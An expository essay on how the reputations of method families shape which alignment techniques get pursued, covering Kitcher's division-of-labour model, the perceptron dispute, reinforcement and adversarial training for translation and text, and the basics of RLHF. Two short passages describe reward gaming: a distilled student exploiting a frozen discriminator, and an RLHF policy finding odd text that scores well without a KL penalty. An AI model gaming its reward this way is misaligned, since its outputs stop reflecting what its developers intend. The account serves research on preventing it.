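# How the reputations of method families shape which alignment techniques are pursued

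## Method families, reputations and the decision to pursue a technique

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as their developers or users intend. Most of its methods come from general machine learning, in which programs improve by fitting data instead of following hand-written rules. A method family is a group of techniques that share a mathematical core. For instance, every reinforcement-learning method learns from sampled outputs and the rewards they earn. Energy-based models, which score every possible output, form another family, as do latent-variable models, which treat the data as depending on unobserved quantities.

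A method family's reputation is what researchers expect of it before they see new evidence about a particular member. For example, someone who groans on hearing that a colleague plans to train a text generator with reinforcement learning is reacting to a reputation, since the colleague hasn't run anything yet. The groan may be a sensible use of experience, because nobody has time to test every idea from scratch. But that experience comes from a particular period, and the expectation can persist after the models and computers of that period have been replaced.

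An alignment technique is a method meant to make an AI system act as its developers or users intend, or to check whether it does. It usually belongs to a family of methods with a history outside safety work, so whether anyone tries it depends partly on what people think of the family's other methods.

### Language models and where safety methods come from

A language model is a probability distribution over text. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a generative probabilistic model of a string. In practice, the model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Multiplying the probabilities of a sentence's tokens gives the probability of the sentence. To generate text, a program draws a token from the distribution, appends it and repeats. A language model doesn't have to be a neural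 network. In 2007, Google's translation researchers built one from counts of short word sequences in two trillion tokens of text. Today's language models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers called weights.

Developers train such a network in stages. In pretraining, they feed it a very large amount of text and adjust its weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The resulting pretrained model continues text fluently but has no particular tendency to answer questions or decline dangerous requests. In fine-tuning, developers train the same network further on a much smaller body of material chosen for a purpose, such as example answers or people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, it can build on abilities the network already has.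 A method that would work poorly for training a network from scratch may therefore work well for fine-tuning a pretrained one.

Safety researchers borrow from general machine learning because the systems they want to control are machine-learning models. They can change a model's behaviour through its training data and training objective, and they can check it by examining the model's outputs or the numbers it computes internally. The software and chips for training large networks also already exist, and a safety technique that cannot run on the largest models is of little use for controlling them. Saphra and colleagues argue that, where data is plentiful, general methods that exploit scale beat methods with expert knowledge built in, a pattern the computer scientist Richard Sutton named the "Bitter Lesson". If they are right, a purpose-built safety method with a lot of hand-made structure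 starts at a disadvantage. The drawback of borrowing a technique is that it comes with a reputation its family earned on other problems.

### Pursuing a method and accepting it

Deciding to work on a method is different from concluding that it works. The philosopher Larry Laudan emphasized this difference in his 1977 book *Progress and Its Problems*. Duerr and Fischer (2025) explain in *Rationally warranted promise* that acceptance depends on whether there is enough evidence to treat an idea as true, while pursuit depends on whether the idea deserves further work. A company accepts an alignment technique when it relies on the technique to release a model, but a researcher can spend a year pursuing one while thinking that it will probably fail.

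The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* summarizes Laudan's rules as accepting the research tradition that has solved the most problems and pursuing the one that is solving problems fastest. A young tradition that has solved few problems can thus merit pursuit long before it merits acceptance. The entry's main objection concerns how to count problems. Explaining the planets could count as one problem or eight, and the answer may depend on which tradition's supporters do the counting. Another defect is that the pursuit rule can never recommend returning to a method family that researchers have dropped, because a family nobody works on solves no problems.

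Duerr and Fischer's own account works better because it is forward-looking. They treat pursuit as an investment under uncertainty, weighing the expected gain in knowledge against the resources needed to get it. Weak forms of reasoning, such as analogy and rules of thumb, are legitimate at this stage even though they would be poor grounds for acceptance. This allows for honest disagreement. *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement* (Lichtenstein, 2021) uses cases from astronomy, geology and biology to argue that many disagreements that seem to be about which theory is most successful now are really about which will be best later, or which questions matter. Two machine-learning researchers can likewise agree on every published number about a method family and still disagree about whether to assign a student to it.

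Whether a technique is worth pursuing also depends on who is deciding. In *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer distinguish what is worth pursuing for an individual from what is worth pursuing for a community, and they apply the idea to technologies as well as theories. A doctoral student with one thesis to write has good reason to avoid a technique that is unlikely to work, even if the field ought to want someone to try it.

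Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, turned that tension into a small mathematical model. Chemists want to find the structure of an important molecule and have two methods for doing so. All agree that method I is more likely to succeed, so each of them, reasoning alone, picks it. If only method II could have worked, they never find the structure. Kitcher thinks that believing in method I while pursuing method II makes no sense for a lone inquirer who wants the truth, and begins to make sense only when other people are already working on method I.

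Suppose, then, that there are N researchers, and that p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each method would succeed with unlimited staff. With n workers a method's chance of success is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where k measures how quickly it responds to extra people. Kitcher assumes, to keep the algebra short, that the two methods cannot both succeed. The field then does best by assigning to method I

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

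workers, and it should divide its effort whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN.

With a hundred researchers, prospects of 0.6 and 0.1, and k = 0.2, the field has a 0.60 chance of an answer if everyone works on the favourite and almost 0.70 if they split about 54 to 46. But if k is only 0.01, kN is 1, which is less than ln 0.6 − ln 0.1 (about 1.8), so the best plan is to keep everyone on the favourite. The argument for spreading out therefore holds only if the field is large enough, or the methods responsive enough, that the last few people on the favourite add next to nothing.

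Kitcher also asked what would happen if the chemists cared only about winning a prize, with an equal chance for everyone on the successful method. Crowding reduces each person's chance of winning, so some people leave the crowded method. With the same numbers (and k back at 0.2), they settle at roughly 87 to 13, which gives the field a 0.69 chance of success, close to the best available. Selfishness serves the field badly when a method needs many workers before it yields much, because nobody gains by switching alone and a large community can stay stuck on its current method. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. The analysis assumes that researchers know the probabilities, which Kitcher admits is an idealisation. In practice they use rough estimates, based partly on reputation.

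### The perceptron dispute

Neural networks are an early example in artificial intelligence of a whole method family losing its standing. In the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell designed the Mark I Perceptron, a neural network built in hardware. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a crude 400-pixel camera feeding a single layer of 512 adjustable weights, which changed as the machine learned to classify images. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book of mathematical results on the limits of single-layer machines. Minsky and Papert belonged to the rival symbolic school, which wrote programs that manipulate symbols by rule. Many readers of the book concluded that no kind of neural network was worth pursuing.

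Olazaran (1991) interviewed participants for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* and found that two of the three main groups had left the field before Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* appeared, one for signal processing and the other for symbolic AI and robotics. Rosenblatt was still at work, but his grants had shrunk, and the Pentagon's research agency was already backing symbolic AI. On networks with several layers, Minsky and Papert had offered only a pessimistic intuitive judgement. David Block, replying for Rosenblatt's side in 1970, called the potential of perceptrons "still mostly unexplored", but few people listened. In a later article, Olazaran attributes the official reading of the book to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own funding and authorities.

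Olazaran's account leaves little room for the possibility that the critics were right, because his school of sociology treats technical superiority as the outcome of a controversy, never its cause. The critics were partly right. The limits of single-layer networks were real, and Olazaran himself records that nobody on Rosenblatt's side had solved the problem of training several layers. But it was a mistake to extend the verdict from single-layer networks to every possible network.

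In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that back-propagation, which passes errors backwards through a network to correct its weights, could train multilayer networks. According to Communications of the ACM, computer scientists saw neural networks as old and discredited in the late 1970s but as new and exciting by the mid-1990s. The family still remained marginal until the 2010s. In 2012 AlexNet, a deep network running on graphics processors, beat every rival in a major image-recognition contest.

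### How much two failures prove

Dismissing a family can be entirely rational, and a little arithmetic shows when. Suppose a researcher gives a family a 0.5 chance of working, where "working" means that it would produce useful results under decent conditions. A family that works still fails any given test with probability 0.2, through bugs or bad luck. One that doesn't work fails with probability 0.95. After one failure, Bayes's rule puts the chance that the family works at

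(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17.

After a second, independent failure it is

(0.5 × 0.2²) / (0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.95²) ≈ 0.04.

Two tests are independent here if, given whether the family works, the result of one doesn't change the probability of the other's result. At a probability of 0.04, a project breaks even only if success is worth about 24 times the project's cost. Most people would rightly drop the family.

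Now suppose that both teams ran their tests on the same weak base model (the network to which they applied the method), so weak that even a working family would fail with probability 0.8. Suppose too that the second failure only repeats the first, because the base model caused both. Then there is really one piece of evidence, and a poor one:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.46.

The estimated probability of success has hardly changed, so the technique is worth pursuing if success is worth a little over twice the cost. A researcher who treats the two papers as separate, fair tests gets 0.04, less than a tenth of the correct probability, despite making no arithmetic error.

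In practice nobody knows that the number is 0.8, but the example suggests two questions about any family with a bad record. Were the failures independent, and have the conditions behind them changed since? A change in conditions is a reason to test the family again, but it doesn't show that the family works. If the new test used a strong base model and also failed, the researcher's estimate would fall from 0.46 to about 0.15, and that doubt would be much better founded.

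Three influences can pull decisions away from this kind of reckoning. The first is the prior beliefs of reviewers, who may need far more persuading about a family they already distrust; experiments on peer review have tested how much such beliefs matter. The second is the supply of compute, or processing power. It limits which families get a fair test, and a method can win simply because it suits the chips of its day (the "hardware lottery"). The third is the incentives that publication venues, employers and funders create. Kitcher's prize gives some researchers a reason to choose the neglected method, but a venue that rewards only quick gains on a familiar benchmark could easily keep them all on the favourite. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that a good spread of effort depends on institutions as well as on any invisible hand.

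Revivals also make better stories than dismissals that held, which distorts the picture. Kitcher mentions two scientists who stubbornly defended minority views. Alexander du Toit defended continental drift through the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that the necessary forces were impossibly large, and geologists eventually accepted it. Joseph Priestley kept defending phlogiston, the supposed substance of fire, but chemists never came round to his view. Kitcher thinks both men did their communities a service, but people who want money for an unpopular idea tell stories like du Toit's.

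Doubts about a method family are sometimes right, as they were about the use of linguistic structure in machine translation. Saphra and colleagues recount that in the years after 2005, translation researchers often used such structure to improve systems that had little training data. When a method of this kind looked promising, Google tried it at industrial scale. The final version of Google's statistical translation system was still a phrase-based lookup table, and the work had produced no lasting inventions based on syntax or semantics. Examples of doubted families that later recovered, however many, cannot show how often such a family deserves another try, because that would also require counting the families that never recovered.

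## Reinforcement learning and adversarial training for text, 2015 to 2021

From 2015, several groups tried reinforcement learning on machine translation, hoping that learning from rewarded samples would fix two faults in the usual training method. By the end of the decade, critics had evidence that some of the improvements had little to do with the rewards. Adversarial training, a related approach in which a second network supplies the reward, fared worse over the same years.

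### Two faults in word-by-word training

A neural translation model is a language model that also takes a source sentence as input. Developers normally train it by maximum likelihood, the same next-word method used in pretraining, with a human translation (the reference) as the text to predict. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) pointed out a mismatch that they called exposure bias. During training, the model is given only correct earlier words, but when it translates a new sentence it has to continue from its own earlier words, some of which will be wrong. Because it was never trained on its own mistakes, one error can lead to another until the sentence becomes incoherent.

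The other fault is that training scores single words while researchers judge whole translations. Their usual measure was BLEU, which checks how many of a translation's sequences of one to four words also occur in the reference, and penalizes translations that are too short. Back-propagation can't train a model on BLEU directly, because the score jumps when one word replaces another and so provides no gradient.

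One remedy for exposure bias needs no reinforcement learning. During training, the developer sometimes feeds the model its own previous word instead of the reference word. But the target stays the same whatever the model has written. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the reference is "I took a long walk". If the model has so far produced "I took a walk", the method teaches it to write "walk" a second time.

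### The REINFORCE update

REINFORCE addresses both faults because it trains the model on its own sentences and can use any score as the reward. Ronald Williams, who had helped introduce back-propagation in 1986, published REINFORCE in 1992. It is the simplest policy-gradient method and raises the probability of sampled outputs in proportion to their reward.

Let P(y) be the probability that a model with weights θ gives to a translation y of some source sentence, and let r(y) be the reward for y, such as its BLEU score. The aim is to maximise the average reward over everything the model might write:

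R(θ) = Σ P(y) r(y), summed over all possible translations y.

To improve R by small steps, one needs its gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises R fastest. The reward of a given sentence doesn't depend on the weights, so only the probabilities change:

∇R = Σ r(y) ∇P(y).

Nobody has to differentiate BLEU. But the sum is hopeless to compute. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁸⁰ possible sentences of twenty words. Sampling could estimate the sum if it were an average over the model's own outputs, that is, if each term carried the factor P(y). A rule of calculus puts that factor in. Because ∇ log P(y) = ∇P(y) / P(y), it follows that ∇P(y) = P(y) ∇ log P(y), and so

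∇R = Σ P(y) r(y) ∇ log P(y).

This is the average of r(y) ∇ log P(y) over sentences drawn from the model. A program can therefore draw one sentence, score it, and change the weights by

Δθ = η r(y) ∇ log P(y),

where η is a small step size. Any single step may point the wrong way, but the steps are right on average.

The gradient estimates are also very noisy, so practitioners subtract a baseline b, usually the average recent reward, from the reward r(y). This doesn't bias the estimates. The extra term averages to b Σ P(y) ∇ log P(y) = b Σ ∇P(y), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The baseline makes better-than-average sentences more probable and worse-than-average ones less so, whereas a reward that is never negative, such as BLEU, would otherwise raise the probability of whatever the model happens to write.

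A language model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. When the model samples a token with probability p, REINFORCE raises that token's score by η(r − b)(1 − p), where η is the learning rate, r is the reward and b is the baseline. It lowers every other token's score by η(r − b) times that token's own probability. Likelihood training makes the same change with the reference token in place of the sampled one and 1 in place of r − b. REINFORCE therefore amounts to likelihood training on the model's own output, weighted by how good that output was, so it can learn only from text the model already produces.

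### MIXER and minimum risk training

Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time, because a model with random weights almost never writes a sentence that earns a reward. Their solution, MIXER, begins with likelihood training. It then uses REINFORCE for the last two or three words of each sentence and, as training continues, extends it a few words at a time until it covers the whole sentence. By the time the model has to explore, it is choosing among a few dozen plausible words at each step instead of about 10,000.

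On German-to-English translation of TED talks, MIXER raised BLEU from 17.74 to 20.73. It also improved headline writing and image captioning. Most of the translation gain didn't require reinforcement learning, since the simpler remedy of feeding the model its own words had already reached 20.12, though that remedy made headlines slightly worse. When Ranzato and colleagues used ROUGE, a measure of how many of the reference's word pairs the output recovers, as the reward on headlines, ROUGE rose but BLEU fell from 8.16 to 5.80.

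Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, took a slightly different approach by minimising risk, or expected loss, which is the same as maximising expected reward. In their example, a source sentence has three possible translations, with losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5 (lower is better). A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has a risk of −0.50. Changing the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 lowers the risk to −0.83.

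Real sentences have far too many candidates for this, so Shen and colleagues draw about a hundred, add the reference, and pretend that these are the only translations there are. Each candidate y in the sample S gets the weight

Q(y) = P(y)^α / Σ P(y′)^α, summed over the candidates y′ in S.

Training then lowers the average loss under Q. The exponent α controls how much a candidate's weight depends on the probability the model assigns it. Shen and colleagues set α to 0.005, which makes the weights nearly equal. A candidate a thousand times as probable as another gets only about 3.5% more weight, so good but improbable candidates have much more influence than they would under REINFORCE.

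Applied to a model already trained by maximum likelihood, minimum risk training raised scores by as much as 7.20 BLEU on Chinese-to-English test sets, a large gain, but by only about 1.5 on English-to-French and English-to-German. Two people also compared 100 pairs of translations without knowing which system had produced which. They preferred the translation from minimum risk training in about 54% of cases and the one from maximum likelihood training in about 23%.

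Reinforcement learning for text had a good reputation at this stage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an overview of the field, presented MIXER and its successors as ways to address exposure bias and to train on the metric researchers cared about.

### Google's human raters

Google tested the idea on a much stronger system, described in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). The company's researchers first trained a model by maximum likelihood for about six days on 96 graphics processors. They then refined it for about three more days with a mixture of likelihood and expected reward, where the reward was a version of BLEU suited to single sentences. The refinement raised BLEU from 38.95 to 39.92 on English-to-French but lowered it slightly on English-to-German, from 24.67 to 24.60.

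Google's researchers combined eight English-to-French models and asked people to rate the translations from 0 to 6. Reinforcement learning raised the combined system's BLEU score from 40.35 to 41.16, but its average human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. Translations written by people averaged 4.82.

The researchers offered three possible explanations. The sample of 500 sentences may have been too small, the BLEU gain may have been too slight for people to notice, or BLEU may not measure what people value in a translation. Shen and colleagues' results fit the second explanation fairly well, since their raters did see a difference when the BLEU gain was several times larger, but Google's experiment could not separate the three. The Google team also found that a simpler change brought some of the same gain without reinforcement learning. They adjusted how the program searches for a translation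 so that it no longer favours short ones or skips parts of the source.

Google left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data because it was unclear whether the method improved translations or only BLEU scores. This decision not to pursue the method was reasonable, since it increased training time by half and the only direct evidence on quality showed no benefit. The reputation of the method family had little to do with the decision, because the team had expected enough of the method to build it into a flagship system.

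### The case against: Choshen and colleagues

The most thorough criticism came three years later, when Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) asked in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* why the method produced gains at all. They used a mathematical argument, a simulation and experiments on a full translation system.

The mathematical argument concerns minimum risk training. Many people treated it as an approximate way of maximising expected reward, and Choshen and colleagues proved that it isn't one. Their counterexample has three possible outputs, a, b and c, with rewards 1, 0 and 0.5. A single weight θ, between 0 and 0.5, sets their probabilities to θ, 2θ² and 1 − θ − 2θ². The expected reward is then

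R(θ) = θ + 0.5(1 − θ − 2θ²) = 0.5 + 0.5θ − θ²,

which is highest at θ = 0.25. Minimum risk training with samples of two settles at about 0.295 instead. The cause is the renormalisation. Q compares candidates only with others in the same sample, and the update ignores the fact that changing θ also changes which samples turn up.

The proof is sound, but the method loses little reward in this example. Expected reward is 0.5625 at the best point and about 0.5605 where the method stops. Choshen and colleagues note that one could rewrite the example to put the two values of the weight arbitrarily far apart, but that would not change the rewards at the two points. The proof shows that the method is not guaranteed to reach the best point, but not that it does badly in practice.

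REINFORCE does have a convergence guarantee, so the question is how long convergence takes. Choshen and colleagues simulated the choice of a single token from a vocabulary of 30,715, starting from probabilities produced by a real translation model. The right token earned a reward of 2, the ten initially most probable tokens earned 1, and all others earned nothing. They made the task easier than real translation by giving exact rewards and using a step size about a thousand times larger than usual. Even so, within 100,000 steps the right token became the most probable only if it had started in second place. When it started below fourth place, its probability hardly changed even after a million steps.

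If the right token has a probability of 0.001, the chance that at least one of 20 samples includes it is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. In the other 98% of cases, the right token is never rewarded, and training strengthens other tokens instead. A 50% chance of drawing the right token at least once would require almost 700 samples. In practice, the program draws between 1 and 20 samples at a time and rarely returns to the same context more than a handful of times.

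How much this matters depends on how often the right token starts out so low. In Choshen and colleagues' translation system, the model already ranked the reference token first in about two-thirds of contexts. In about half of the remaining contexts, it ranked the token fourth or lower, and the simulation suggests that REINFORCE can do almost nothing in those cases.

Their full-scale experiment used German-to-English news translation. Reinforcement learning with a reward based on BLEU raised the system's score from 30.31 to 30.73, a small but consistent gain. They then repeated the training with a constant reward of 1 for every output. The score rose to 30.72, so almost all of the improvement appeared even when the reward contained no information about translation quality.

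Choshen and colleagues' explanation is the peakiness effect, in which training concentrates probability on tokens that were already likely. If a token has a probability of 0.8 and the reward is always 1, about four samples in five will be that token, and each raises its score by 0.2 of a step. The fifth will be another token and lowers the first token's score by 0.8 of a step, so the average change is zero, as expected in theory. But if a context comes up only once or twice in training, the updates will most likely all raise the token's score, and each increase makes the token more likely to be sampled again. In the translation system, average entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) fell from 3.45 to 2.82 after training with the BLEU reward. Choshen and colleagues expected a sharper distribution to raise BLEU by itself, because a study of adversarial text generators, discussed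 below, had found something similar.

They concluded that the reinforcement-learning practices then common in translation were likely to help only when the starting model was already nearly right, and that the weaknesses of these practices "may ultimately prevent them from being truly useful". They did not reject reinforcement learning as a whole, and their closing pages recommend borrowing better exploration methods from other areas of the field, such as learning from samples drawn by a model that explores more.

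### The reply: Kiegeland and Kreutzer

The constant-reward result was alarming for anyone hoping to train language models on human preferences, because if rewards made no difference, a model could never learn from feedback what it had not learned from its original data. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, called that prospect "quite dire" and tested whether rewards really made no difference.

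They suspected that the earlier experiment had left the model too little to learn, because Choshen and colleagues had used the same news text for pretraining and reinforcement learning. So they set up two tests on German-to-English TED talks, both with BLEU scores as rewards. In one, the starting model had already trained on TED talks. In the other, it had trained on data from the 2015 news-translation competition and had to adapt to the talks. The table gives BLEU on the test set when the model picks the most probable token at each step.

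| Further training | Start: TED talks | Start: other text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.49 | 19.74 |
| Policy gradient, constant reward | 33.53 | 19.74 |
| Policy gradient, BLEU reward | 33.84 | 22.34 |
| Policy gradient, BLEU reward minus average | 34.20 | 24.31 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.52 | 26.98 |
| Ordinary training on TED references | not reported | 28.25 |

Minimum risk training worked best in both tests, despite its defective theory. When the model had already been trained on similar material, no method gained much more than one point. Under domain shift, the reward made a large difference. A constant reward produced no gain, plain policy gradient gained 2.6 points, and minimum risk training gained 7.2. That was about 85% of the gain from ordinary training on the reference translations, even though minimum risk training used the references only to compute scores.

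With the usual step size, a constant reward made translations worse, so the exact tie at 19.74 probably means that no later version of the model beat the starting one. With a smaller step size, Kiegeland and Kreutzer saw an average gain of 0.09 points. With either step size, the constant reward sharpened the distribution more than any other method in the test, but translations showed little or no improvement.

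Another reason to doubt that sharpening explains these results is that a program that always picks the most probable token produces the same sentence after its probabilities sharpen, provided their order stays the same. A rise from 19.74 to 26.98 under this procedure must come from changes in which token ranks first.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that low-ranked tokens could move up, helped by two standard reinforcement learning techniques. Sampling at a higher temperature flattens the distribution so that unlikely tokens come up more often, and subtracting the average reward lets the program make bad outputs less likely as well as good ones more likely. Under domain shift, however, sampling at a higher temperature did worse than sampling at a lower one (21.26 BLEU against 23.27), perhaps because a model exploring in an unfamiliar domain produces too many bad outputs.

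Choshen and colleagues gained 0.41 points from a constant reward on familiar material, but Kiegeland and Kreutzer gained only 0.04. Their systems, data and settings all differed, and neither paper identifies which of these explains the gap. When the total effect is half a point, it is hard to separate the effect of the reward from side effects. The domain-shift test is stronger evidence because its effects are several times larger.

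### What was left of the criticism

The objection that reinforcement learning needs a good starting model still stood, because both sides agreed with it. Kiegeland and Kreutzer state that all their methods would fail if trained from scratch, since a random model never produces a translation with a non-zero reward. Ranzato and colleagues had found the same in 2015. However, the strength of this objection depends on the model as well as the method. If a better pretrained model gives the right token a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.001, 20 samples include it about 64% of the time instead of 2%. This matters for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and for reasoning models.

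The proof about minimum risk training also still holds, though it has had little practical effect. Google's concern about BLEU still applies too, because Kiegeland and Kreutzer used BLEU as both the reward and the measure of success. Their experiments show that a model can learn from a reward, but not whether people would prefer the result. The claim that the content of the reward hardly matters turned out to be wrong, at least in general.

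Surveys from the time show that reinforcement learning had a lukewarm reputation for text. Stahlberg (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation*, wrote that it had brought "some gains in the past in isolated experiments" but that it was hard to improve on stronger systems with it. He also noted that it needed a lot of computing power and that Google's human ratings had been disappointing. Uc-Cetina, Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on reinforcement learning for language processing*, described deep reinforcement learning for language as "still in its infancy" compared with supervised learning. They found this surprising, given its success in games such as Go, and thought it was still very challenging to use in real systems with huge datasets.

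Many researchers went on using reinforcement learning for text even though they thought it was computationally demanding and unreliable, and had experiments to support that view. Research on neural networks, by contrast, collapsed after 1969. Choshen and colleagues themselves described minimum risk training as the procedure of choice in much recent work. Later work on translation was modestly favourable. *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023) reports a slight edge for reinforcement learning over a comparable system without it, with the strongest results coming from combining it with a procedure that selects among many candidate translations. The study relied mainly on a learned metric that tracks human judgement closely and was not used in training, which partly answers Google's objection.

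### Text GANs

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) make a useful comparison, because researchers brought them to text for the same reason and often trained them with the same REINFORCE update. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator produces samples, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that a given sample is real data. They train against each other on a single objective,

average of log D(x) over real x + average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated x,

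which the discriminator tries to raise and the generator tries to lower. As the discriminator gets better at spotting fakes, the generator has to produce more convincing ones. By the late 2010s GANs were extremely popular in computer vision. And since a text GAN's generator practises on its own output, it should not suffer from exposure bias.

With images, back-propagation can pass from the discriminator through the pixels into the generator, which can then be adjusted to change each pixel slightly. This doesn't work with text, because a word can't be changed slightly. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) solved the problem by using the discriminator's output as a reward and training the generator by policy gradient. The discriminator can score only complete sentences, so the program scores a partial sentence by completing it several times at random and averaging the results.

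Variants followed, including RankGAN, MaliGAN and LeakGAN. *Neural Text Generation* (2018), a survey by researchers who had worked on SeqGAN and LeakGAN, called SeqGAN's results promising. Later that year, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues showed in *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) that the results came largely from a flaw in how people measured them.

SeqGAN's main test used an artificial language. A fixed random network, the oracle, defined the true probability of every sentence, and researchers scored each generator by how probable its sentences were under the oracle. A generator that only repeated one very probable sentence would score extremely well. The usual test on real text had the same weakness, because it rewarded sentences for resembling a reference collection and ignored variety. GANs are prone to this lack of variety, called mode collapse, in which the generator covers only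 a small part of what the data contain.

Caccia and colleagues compared the GANs with a likelihood-trained model whose sampling temperature they lowered. Temperature divides the model's scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities, so changing it requires no extra training. If three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, halving the temperature squares these values and rescales them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Likely words become more likely, which makes the text cleaner and less varied.

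On the artificial language, where a lower score is better, SeqGAN scored 8.74 and the best of its successors scored 6.91. The likelihood-trained model scored 9.40 at normal temperature, so the GANs looked like an advance, but it scored 5.50 when the temperature was lowered to 0.4. With the temperature near zero, it scored 4.58 by writing the same sentence over and over, which shows that the test was a poor measure of quality.

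A fair comparison has to consider quality and variety together, so Caccia and colleagues ran each model at many temperatures and plotted quality against variety. On news text, the likelihood-trained model was better than every GAN at every level of variety. The GANs lost even though Caccia and colleagues built their own from the best features of earlier ones and tried 300 configurations of it, six times as many as for the likelihood-trained model. The best configurations had long likelihood pretraining and very small adversarial steps, so adversarial training had changed them least. Entropy dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began.

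Choshen and colleagues drew on this finding and proposed the peakiness effect as its cause. The two bodies of work share an update rule and a side effect, and both used models that were weak by later standards, so they are not independent failures of reinforcement learning on text.

The result also weakened the original reason for trying GANs. If exposure bias were the main cause of poor text, likelihood training should have done worst on long passages, but it still outperformed GANs there. Caccia and colleagues concluded that exposure bias did less harm than the difficulty of adversarial training itself. Work continued for a while, and *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) considerably narrowed the gap with likelihood training, producing text that was slightly more consistent across whole passages but somewhat less fluent locally. But adversarial training was harder and more expensive,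 so it needed to do more than nearly match likelihood training. Stahlberg's survey called adversarial training for language "rather brittle", and no one answered this criticism by showing a large gain under other conditions, as had happened with the doubts about reinforcement learning in translation.

### Adversarial training in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial training of language models has since returned in a narrower role, in distillation, where a smaller student model learns to imitate a stronger teacher. Often the student's developers can see only the teacher's text, because the teacher's owner keeps its weights and probabilities private. The simplest approach is to train the student on that text by maximum likelihood, but this brings back exposure bias. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes the problem in nearly the same terms used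 in 2015, as a mismatch between fixed demonstrations and the histories a model encounters in use. On-policy distillation addresses this mismatch by training the student on text it has written itself.

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) trains a student model together with a discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell the student's answers from the teacher's, and its score is the student's reward. In one experiment the researchers trained the discriminator first and then froze it. After about 300 steps the student was exploiting it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked nothing like the teacher's. When the discriminator kept learning alongside the student, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. Training two networks against each other had made early text GANs hard to train, but here it kept the student from gaming the reward. *Persistent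 Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) continues this line of work.

The conditions have changed as the older criticism would suggest. The student is a pretrained model that already writes fluently, and it goes through a warm-up stage before adversarial training starts. It also has a particular teacher to imitate, whereas SeqGAN had to learn to write from a collection of sentences. These changes do not overturn what Caccia and colleagues found about GANs as a replacement for likelihood training. The frozen-discriminator experiment compares two kinds of reward, so it does not show whether a simpler adjustment, such as lowering the temperature, would have some of the same benefit.

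## Reinforcement learning from human feedback and its spread after 2017

A small group at OpenAI and DeepMind began using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) while translation researchers were still debating BLEU. RLHF learns a reward from people's comparisons of outputs, then trains a model against that reward. It relies on policy gradients, which had disappointed many people in translation, but within about six years most leading chatbots had been trained with RLHF.

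### Comparisons and the reward model

RLHF suits tasks where people can recognise a good result but can't write a formula for it. A person could in principle score everything the model does, but reinforcement learning may need thousands of hours of practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) avoided the need for people to score everything by training a second network, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer. The main model learns from the reward model's scores, and people judge only a small sample of its output.

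People also find it easier to compare two outputs than to give one a consistent mark. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns such comparisons into scores. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

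Developers train the reward model by minimising −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the model gave option A a probability of 0.88 and the person chose A, the loss is 0.13. If the person chose option B, the loss is 2.12, so confident mistakes change the scores most. The formula assumes that everyone's preferences lie on one scale, which is plainly false of people in general. Christiano and colleagues allowed for error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time.

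### The objective and the KL penalty

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and let ρ(y|x) be the starting model's probability for the same answer. RLHF then looks for the π that maximises

J(π) = average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) ],

where the prompts x come from a fixed collection and the answers y come from π itself. The second term is the KL penalty, a cost for moving the output distribution away from the starting model's. With β at 0.1, an answer that training has made a thousand times more likely loses 0.1 × log 1000, or about 0.69, from its reward.

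The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only on text like the text people compared. Without the penalty, the model being trained will eventually find strange text that scores well but reads badly. The penalty also discourages the model from putting all its probability on a few answers, the side effect that Choshen and colleagues had noticed in translation.

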